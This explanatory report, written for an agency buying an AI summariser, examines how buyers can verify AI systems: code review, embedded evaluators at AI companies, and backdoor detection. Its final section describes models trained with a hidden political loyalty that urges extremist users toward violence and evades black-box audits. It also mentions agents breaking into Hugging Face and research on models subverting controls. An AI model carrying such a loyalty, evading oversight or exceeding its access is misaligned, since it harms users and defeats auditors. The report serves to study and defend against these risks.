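In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. TikTok argued that its proposed agreement would protect national security while restricting speech less than the law did. The court assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Under that test, TikTok's argument could succeed only if the agreement would serve the government's aims as well as the law, or almost as well.

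TikTok wanted further proceedings to resolve disputed facts, including whether Oracle could review the code. The D.C. Circuit found no factual dispute that mattered. The government did not deny that the agreement set a 180-day deadline, or that standard industry methods could speed up the work, but after long technical discussions with Oracle it doubted that the result would be good enough. The judges treated this as a national-security judgement, which courts leave to the president and Congress. They noted that officials had held dozens of meetings and considered many drafts before rejecting the proposal. They also thought that deep government involvement in a communications platform would raise free-speech problems, which the benefits agency would not face with a summariser.

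The ruling is therefore weak evidence about how well code review works. The court saw no test of whether Oracle's analysts could find a planted change, and it accepted that the agreement would reduce the risks to some extent. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States.

Trust mattered more to the outcome than the number of lines of code. The government did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith, and it thought it could not monitor the company closely enough to make up for that. One of TikTok's witnesses objected that outside monitors exist because trust is lacking, and that the government had accepted them for other companies, including Chinese ones, that had broken national security laws. The objection has some force, but a monitor can investigate an illegal shipment more easily than the motive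 for promoting a video. An AI buyer should also consider whether a breach would leave evidence that a reviewer could find.

### The 2026 deal and its safeguards

The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump chose not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of TikTok's American operations and user data to a joint venture. American and global investors own 80.1 per cent of it and ByteDance owns 19.9 per cent, WHMI reported. Oracle, MGX and Silver Lake are among the lead investors, according to MeriTalk.

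ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, whose employees are supposed to review the source code and retrain the algorithm on American users' data to guard against manipulation. Oracle hosts the system and will "assist" with the code review. When the plan emerged, critics called Oracle's role a repeat of Project Texas, as Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported.

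The new arrangement changes who has an interest in the result. Under Project Texas, Oracle reviewed ByteDance's code as a supplier. Now the joint venture reviews the code for its own product, with help from one of its owners. The investors have good reason to look for Chinese interference, because a scandal could destroy what they bought. But they also have reasons not to delay popular features or publish embarrassing findings.

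In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey, who had opposed the 2024 law and wanted to keep TikTok available, wrote to both companies. A statement from his office lists three objections to the code review (Office of Senator Markey, 2026): the algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, reviewers would have to distinguish malicious code from legitimate tools for selecting videos, and a more thorough review would delay updates. The Justice Department made the first two arguments in 2024 to support a forced sale. Both still apply because the sale left ByteDance's code in use.

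In his letter to Oracle, Markey (2026) gave an example of the third problem, in which China hides malicious code in an urgent security patch. At 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line patch takes ten hours to read, and attackers could exploit the flaw it fixes while reviewers read it. Installing a patch unread is also dangerous, as Huawei's patch for its broadband equipment showed. A workable rule might be to install urgent patches at once, review them within a day, and keep the previous version ready in case the reviewers find a problem.

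Markey also asked what retraining would involve. The venture had not explained whether it would retrain the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, when it would finish, or whether the data would include users' behaviour as well as their profiles. Training new models from scratch would discard whatever ByteDance's models had learned, but some of the old behaviour could survive if engineers started from ByteDance's weights and trained them only a little further. Even new models would be trained towards the goals set in the licensed code, so reviewers would need to check how that code measures a recommendation's success. Retraining would not affect heating, because staff choose those videos themselves.

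Oracle had already refused repeated requests from Markey's staff for a briefing. Markey asked for written answers by 18 June, including whether anyone had finished reviewing the original licensed code and whether Oracle's own employees would read any of it. Neither company appears to have answered publicly.

Investors in TikTok's competitors have also challenged the deal in court. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that it preserves a deep operational relationship with ByteDance and that ByteDance can still promote propaganda to Americans and take their data. A whistleblower has asked to join the case. These allegations come from people with a financial interest in TikTok's rivals, but a company insider might know about instructions that no code review would reveal.

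The federal government has meanwhile allowed TikTok back onto its own devices. In a July opinion for the White House, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) confirmed its earlier advice that the American version does not pose the kind of risk that led to the ban. It had based that advice on statements in a letter from the joint venture's general counsel. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the instructions that had kept the app off government devices. If the benefits agency received a similar letter from its provider, it could at least ask to see the review reports behind it.

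## What AI companies let outsiders inspect

An agency that cannot arrange its own review may hope to rely on someone else's. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside the companies, with access to material that customers never see. At OpenAI this can include source code and training data. But the researchers are mostly studying whether the models could behave dangerously, so the benefits agency may not learn from them whether its files are safe or whether one engineer could alter a summary.

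### METR at Anthropic

METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff began working inside the company. At first it relied on what Anthropic sent. In 2025 METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. For its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

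Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six members have company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026). METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto, but Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

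Employee-like access may cover less than a buyer would assume. Few employees can copy the weights at a company that fears theft, and a risk-assessment team has little need for records of which engineers logged in to the production servers. An insider would be most likely to leave traces in those records, so the agency should ask whether METR has seen them.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying these confidential details could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)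 agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public wording was consistent with the estimate but left out how close it was to doubling. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out, and the agency has no other way to learn of such omissions.

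A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not hold the company to account because it has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to step aside from an audit. METR disagreed with Anthropic in November, which suggests that these ties have not stopped it from voicing disagreement. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

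Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluations, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

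### OpenAI's four agreements

Outside testers used to work under stricter terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that testers signed non-disclosure agreements and by default received models intended for the public. If a test required it, they could get early versions, versions without safety measures, or the model's reasoning text. OpenAI reviewed and approved what testers published, and its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

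Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a nearly finished model was not enough. It cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. A buyer worried about insiders could make the same argument, since no test of the summariser will show who was able to change it.

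On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and time with the engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs (list quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The monitoring systems watch for misbehaviour by models and are separate from security logs of what employees did. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

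Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice. In the first stage, they can see selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of interventions in training. These records might interest the agency more than anything else in the four agreements, because tampering by an engineer could appear in them. But Apollo will be investigating whether training rewarded a model for subversion, not whether someone on the staff tampered with it.

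OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish an employee's claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may also report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also hold back a warning about an insider, since a colleague's suspicion is often hard to prove without the company's help.

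METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts at a task. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test OpenAI's monitors. If the agency's summariser uses an OpenAI model, the agency should ask whether that model came from the run METR examined.

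*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, gives the fullest account of its terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts, and the documents making its case for safety. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team. The agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about internal-only models. This matters less to a buyer, who will only use released models, than to people worried about what OpenAI runs internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

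Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A buyer of an AI system should not expect Goodfire to provide the kind of independent verdict that METR or Apollo might give.

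Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell short of that pledge, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

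Attackers also target reviewers, which partly explains why OpenAI wants reviewers to work in a secure environment on its own site. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May other attackers probed METR's servers and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

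### What governments can test

Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute, regularly test AI models. Anthropic has given both of them access to its systems during development, for continuing tests rather than a single inspection before release. The company values their knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence, and has used their feedback to strengthen its defences against misuse. The tests look for ways around a model's safeguards, which a foreign spy might exploit but a bribed engineer would not need.

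On 1 August 2026, the White House finalised a separate, voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, has a key role in it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. Few reviewers can match the NSA's skills, but the agency also hacks foreign computers, so a hospital abroad might wonder what it would do with a flaw it found.

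Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, sued four federal offices in September to learn the scheme's contents, participants and legal basis. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the government of deciding, without oversight from Congress, which products companies may release. The secrecy makes the scheme nearly useless to buyers. The benefits agency could not tell whether the government had tested its provider's model, or what any test covered.

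Outside auditors may soon add to this evidence. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting the accord, so some companies might meet the deadline without bringing in anyone new.

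### What a customer gets

US federal agencies have often had much less information than these reviewers. Their 2024 inventories of AI uses included more than 100 systems affecting people's safety or rights for which the agency did not have the source code. In 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced the separate safety and rights categories with a single "high-impact" category, so later inventories are hard to compare with that figure. Without the code, those agencies could not check even simple things, such as whether a system keeps the files it receives, though lacking it does not prove that an agency was careless.

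Customers can read the documents that companies publish, but these contain little about training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the five largest public sources of OpenAI's training data as "Not disclosed". OpenAI did name its web crawler and explain how website owners could block it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists only broad categories, such as crawling, licensing, the company's own products and data it generates itself. Neither report would help the agency find out whether somebody had added doctored fraud files to the training data.

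| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | Limits on publication | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much like the company's own risk team | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | Two reports on 5 November, one without most of its key evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, training data, training records and monitors | Redactions and delays; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it | Two reports planned |
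| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Redactions and delays | First assessment planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Redactions and delays; nothing about internal-only models | One report planned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Redactions and delays; written mainly for OpenAI | Some findings planned |
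| CAISI and the UK institute at Anthropic | Systems during development | Feedback goes to Anthropic | Weaknesses found in safeguards |
| US voluntary scheme | Closed models before release | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Auditors under the accord | To be settled | To be settled | Companies have until 31 December to hire them |
| Customer of a hosted model | Published documents and whatever the contract adds | Set by the contract | – |

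### Relying on someone else's review

How much should a clean report reassure the agency? Take its earlier guess of a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw in file storage, with a review catching half of such flaws. If its own review found nothing, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. With another party's report, the agency also has to guess whether the reviewers looked at the storage code and whether it would have heard about a flaw. Let p be the original chance of a flaw, and q the chance that a flaw, if there is one, would reach the agency through the report. If the report mentions no flaw, the chance becomes

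p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the reviewers covered the storage code, a 50 per cent chance that they would find the flaw if they did, and a 50 per cent chance that the finding would survive redaction. The chance that the report would reveal an existing flaw, q, is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075, and a report that mentions no flaw lowers the chance of one only from 10 per cent to 9.3 per cent. If the agency then learns that the reviewers did cover the storage code and that the provider removed nothing about it, q rises to 0.5 and the chance of a flaw drops to about 5 per cent, the same as after the agency's own review. Asking about scope and redactions is much cheaper than commissioning a review.

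Reviewers' statements about redactions are therefore worth reading closely. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for a joint study of risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can check most of that report's reasoning, but they have to trust METR's judgement in the November assessment of Anthropic, because most of the key evidence was removed. METR also found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different conclusion.

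A bad finding is more useful to other buyers than a good one. If METR found that OpenAI's monitors missed obvious misconduct, every customer would have reason to worry, because the same staff and systems probably support many products. But a clean result for one training run is little evidence about a model from another run, and no evidence about the settings or prompts that an integrator added later. Reviews can also be out of date. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July came out almost four months later, and a customer signing in December might be buying a newer model.

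The agency should ask the provider which versions the reviewers examined, when, and what access they requested but did not get. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers. It will also document its working conditions against the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, and the agency could ask other reviewers to do the same. If the published report has too little detail, the agency could ask to read the unredacted version in a review room, or ask the provider to let the reviewers say whether they saw anything that would allow a single employee to change a model unnoticed. If the provider refuses, the agency should give the report little weight on that point, though a refusal would not prove that anything was wrong.

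### When the weights are public

A buyer of an open-weight model can test it without anyone's permission and can make better use of other people's tests. If a hospital publishes its tests of a model and a hash of the weights, the buyer can compare that hash with the hash of its own copy to confirm that the results apply to the same file, and can then repeat the tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders cannot repeat most of the work that METR did inside Anthropic.

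Companies that release a model's weights do not usually release a full account of how it was trained. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, describes the network in detail, down to a learned adjustment in each attention head, and the company has released the code that splits text into tokens. But the documentation describes the training data in only a few lines, as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, with harmful material filtered out. A buyer can examine the finished model without learning which documents it was trained on or who chose them.

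Other people's tests also stop applying once somebody changes the model. If an integrator trains gpt-oss further on old fraud cases, the new weights will have a new hash, and no earlier review will have covered anything the integrator's staff put into those cases. The agency could ask for the additional training data, which is likely to be small enough for people to read in full. It could then train its own copy from the public weights on the same data and compare the two models' summaries of the same files.

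## Experiments on finding flaws by reading code

We can't tell how many flaws Huawei's reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many the code contained. To measure what share of flaws reviewers find, researchers have to give them code whose flaws are already known. Most of these experiments use flaws that imitate ordinary mistakes, and only a few test whether reviewers can find flaws that a programmer inserted on purpose.

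### Human reviewers

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, considers code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. Experiments with ordinary developers are less encouraging. In one, described in the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Some of these allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. No reviewer found all seven, and most did poorly. Results varied widely, and experience and education made no clear difference. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings doesn't prove that a reviewer was careful.

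Some flaws are much harder to notice than others with the same cause. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants, most of them software developers, about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code failed to check what users typed. In the version given to 80 participants, this allowed SQL injection, a textbook example, and 52 of them (65 per cent) noticed it. The other 66 received a version that accepted negative numbers, which a user could exploit, and only 14 (21 per cent) noticed.

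The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the problem with negative numbers. The remaining 60, or 41 per cent of all participants, never found the flaw. Several of them mistook an unrelated bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

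Telling reviewers at the start to focus on security helps more. In Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues' *Less is More* (2022), 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two planted flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated method |
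|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist of 22 items | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with seven items chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction roughly tripled the share of developers who found the outdated method. Braz and colleagues write that it made developers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Neither checklist made a significant difference, although both had items that pointed to the planted flaws. The only uninstructed participant to notice the logged passwords worked at a bank that warns its staff about card numbers in logs. Others had concentrated on how the code was organised, or assumed that somebody else would assess its security.

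If a provider tells the benefits agency that a second engineer reviews every change, the agency should ask what those engineers look for, since they may all be checking code style. A hint might not be enough to change what they look for. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports an experiment in which priming 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles did not significantly change their reviews.

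A specialist firm would probably do better than most of these participants. Two security engineers tried the website code before the main experiment, and each found both flaws. But they had only 160 lines to read, while the agency's reviewers might face hundreds of thousands. The agency's earlier guess that a review would catch half of the serious flaws may therefore be optimistic for code that nobody has time to read in full.

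If two people read the code independently and each has a 46 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 71 per cent (1 − 0.54²). The gain from a second reader will be smaller if both have the same gaps in their knowledge, as two engineers with the same training might.

### AI reviewers

In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built systems that searched open-source software for planted flaws and tried to repair them without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, the detection rate was 37 per cent. DARPA originally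 gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70, so some accounts report that the systems found 77 per cent.

The average cost per task was about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including proof of a flaw, a repair, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking these. The cost per planted flaw found was much higher, at about $6,650. This figure is based on the teams' total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, which also covered the repairs and the 18 real flaws.

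DARPA also said that the systems had analysed 54 million lines of code. The 24 projects behind the scored challenges, listed in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), total only about 9.6 million lines. Half of those lines belong to one program, Wireshark, which appeared in seven challenges. DARPA's figure probably counts a project again each time it appeared. Even 9.6 million lines is far more than any human team could read during the six-day final.

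The systems used fuzzing as well as code reading to find these flaws. Fuzzing feeds a program many altered inputs and watches for crashes. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the parts of the software that contained the flaws. It could find 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. Inputs to the Java programs often had to follow strict formats, which random changes tend to break. Language models therefore seem to have been most useful where a system had to understand the code to construct a valid input.

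Engineering problems affected the scores too. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have placed in the top three. The 86 per cent is the combined result of seven systems, so a buyer who used only one should expect less. But language models have improved a great deal since the final, so a system built with current ones would probably find more.

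The rules discouraged false alarms. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, and it lost points for inaccurate submissions. The third-placed team would have come second without its penalty. The agency could adopt a similar rule, so that the provider's engineers spent time only on flaws that the reviewers had demonstrated. But the rule suits flaws that cause a crash or set off another automatic check. If a mistake in the serving code let another customer open the agency's files, the program would keep running normally, and a reviewer would have to know who was allowed to see each file to recognise the problem.

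In *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that CISA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to search government code for flaws that spies or criminals could exploit. The report relied on three people who spoke to Reuters. Mythos had reportedly found flaws in classified American systems during an earlier test, but the article gives no detection rate or false-alarm count for CISA's work.

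### Backdoors planted on purpose

DARPA's organisers wrote most of their flaws by hand and modelled them on past vulnerabilities, which were mostly accidents. A backdoor works as its author intended, so it may never cause a crash, and the author has a reason to make it look ordinary. A high score on flaws modelled on accidents is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would find a backdoor.

Automatic tools can look for backdoors by comparing versions of a program. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes one called Lily, which fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records its system calls, such as those that open a file or start another program. Lily raises an alarm if an input produces behaviour that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not show. It then directs a person to the lines responsible, usually fewer than a dozen, even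 in releases that change millions of lines.

The test of Lily covered 13 popular open-source projects, with 13 backdoored and 432 safe changes, and 50 backdoored and 50 safe releases. On average, Lily detected 90 per cent of the backdoored changes and 83 per cent of the backdoored releases. Its false-alarm rates were 0.2 per cent for changes and 4.3 per cent for releases.

Finding a backdoor in a compiled program without its source code is harder. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues gave AI agents such programs and the tools that security specialists use to take them apart. A skilled person could have spotted the backdoors fairly easily, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found only 49 per cent of them. When a program had no backdoor, the models still reported a problem 28 per cent of the time. Quesma, the company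 that ran the test, published better results in a later table in *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46 per cent with no false alarms at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, but only 9 per cent without it. The newest models in the table date from early 2026, so current ones may do considerably better.

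False alarms matter more in a search for backdoors than in a search for ordinary flaws, because backdoors are so rare. Suppose that a share r of the items under review contain one, that a tool detects a share d of these, and that it raises a false alarm on a share f of the clean ones. The share of its alarms that are real is then

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

The last column below assumes that one item in 1,000 has a backdoor, which is probably too high for a reputable provider.

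| Tool | Items under review | Backdoors found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | Single changes to source code | 90% | 0.2% | 31% |
| Lily | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (xhigh) | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% | Unclear |

The entry for GPT-5.2-Codex is unclear because Quesma's test has only 33 tasks, and only some of them involve clean programs. A model that raises false alarms on several per cent of clean programs could raise none in such a small sample.

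Lily is accurate enough on single changes to be useful. At TikTok's pace of 1,000 changes a day, it would raise about two false alarms, which one engineer could investigate. But Lily can only detect a backdoor added after the first version it examines, so that version needs a separate audit. Kokkonis and colleagues also designed it for backdoors that give an intruder access or extra privileges. The bribed engineer only wants to leave the care company out of summaries, and a line of code that did this would not need to use the operating system in any unusual way.

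Reviewers can dismiss a false alarm much faster when they have the source code. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would run the text of a setting as a command, but the source code showed that the program read the setting as a number. Dismissing a real flaw is a more worrying mistake. Grabowski and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 found the planted code, took it for a normal feature and moved on without checking where its commands came from. The agency should therefore ask its reviewers, human or AI, to list the suspicious passages they decided were harmless and give their reasons. Somebody else can then check that list much faster than they could repeat the review.

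### What the experiments leave out

Real systems have connections that test programs lack. In OXD Labs' *Can a coding agent trace where government data goes?* (2026), developers built a conventional scanner to find every place an application sends sensitive data. It did well on artificial examples but missed several obvious routes in a working government application, including text messages, email and a central logging system. An AI agent that followed the structure of the code found such routes without a list of what to look for.

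Some destinations were not in the code, because the application received addresses and passwords only when someone installed it. The benefits agency's reviewers might read a line that copies each fraud file to a logging server and still not know whose server it is. They need to see the live system's settings, and preferably a record of its network traffic. OXD's tool marks a destination as unknown when the evidence does not show what it is, which is better than assuming that the data stays where it should.

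Providers usually store passwords and access keys separately from the code. Reviewers do not need to read the keys, but they should find out who can use them. An engineer with a valid key to the fraud files could copy the files without exploiting any flaw, and even a perfect reading of the code would not reveal this risk.

Unlike in a real review, the human participants read a short piece of code on a web page and could not question its author. The Berkeley dissertation compared nine versions of the same application and found that reading code and attacking the running program complement each other, so the agency's engineers should do both. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers could find behaviour that a model had learned in training. Finding such behaviour requires experiments on the model itself.

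### AI tools in the review room

AI tools let reviewers cover much more code, but the results can vary between runs. When OXD ran an early version of its agent five times on identical code, the agent reported 0, 4, 1, 5 and 4 high-risk findings, and four of the five reports failed the developers' own checks. The developers then gave the agent less to decide. It now identifies a possible problem and points to the relevant lines, while ordinary software copies those lines into the report and calculates the risk. If the lines do not exist, the software discards the finding.

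The agency's reviewers could run an AI tool several times in the first days, pool its findings, and spend most of their time checking those findings. They should still themselves read the code that opens and sends the fraud files. Otherwise they would check only the code the tool flagged and miss any flaws elsewhere.

The provider may object to the model reviewers choose. OpenAI, for example, would probably not let reviewers send its source code to a model on Anthropic's servers. Running Anthropic's model inside OpenAI's review room would keep the code there, but Anthropic would have to trust a competitor with its weights.

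An open-weight model avoids both problems because reviewers can install it on a computer with no outside connection. OXD adapted its tool to work this way, and Grabowski and colleagues expect organisations with sensitive software to rely more on local models. Reviewers might lose some accuracy. In Quesma's table, the best open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, found 25 per cent of the backdoors, about half as many as the leading models.

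The provider could also offer its own model, which may be the strongest available and already has access to the code. That would be reasonable when searching for accidental flaws, which the provider also wants to find. It is a poor choice if the agency suspects an insider, who could test a change on the same model and revise it until the model no longer flagged it. An insider would find it harder to prepare for a second tool that the provider's staff have not been able to test against.

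The agency can measure how well any tools the reviewers use work on this code. With the provider's agreement, an outside specialist could plant ten flaws in a copy inside the review room and keep their locations secret. If the reviewers find s of S planted flaws and n real ones, the code probably contains about nS/s real flaws. Finding six of the ten planted flaws and 12 real ones would suggest a total of 20 real flaws, with eight still to find. The estimate assumes that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones, which is plausible for common programming mistakes but not for a deliberately hidden backdoor.

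## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in models

To test whether reviewers can detect something a model learned in training, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and have other people or AI agents look for it. The results so far should worry a buyer who can only ask the model questions. Access to the weights helped reviewers in some experiments and misled them in others. Reviewers did best when they could compare the model with a clean version or search its training data.

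### Questioning a model with a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. In new conversations, the loyalty activated in about 70 per cent of the cases that should have set it off, at all three sizes. It activated in at most 2.5 per cent of cases where the user was not extreme, and in at most 1 per cent where the user supported a different politician.

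They then tried to expose it with five black-box techniques based on fixed prompts. They asked the model about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer or of its private notes, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. All five techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, when the auditor was looking for a secret loyalty, and even when the auditor knew what kind of user activated it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best detection rate was 17 per cent (five of 30 attempts), from asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions.

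Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that holds long conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones until it had both the politician's identity and the activating condition. Even then, the smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, compared with 40 per cent for the loyal version.

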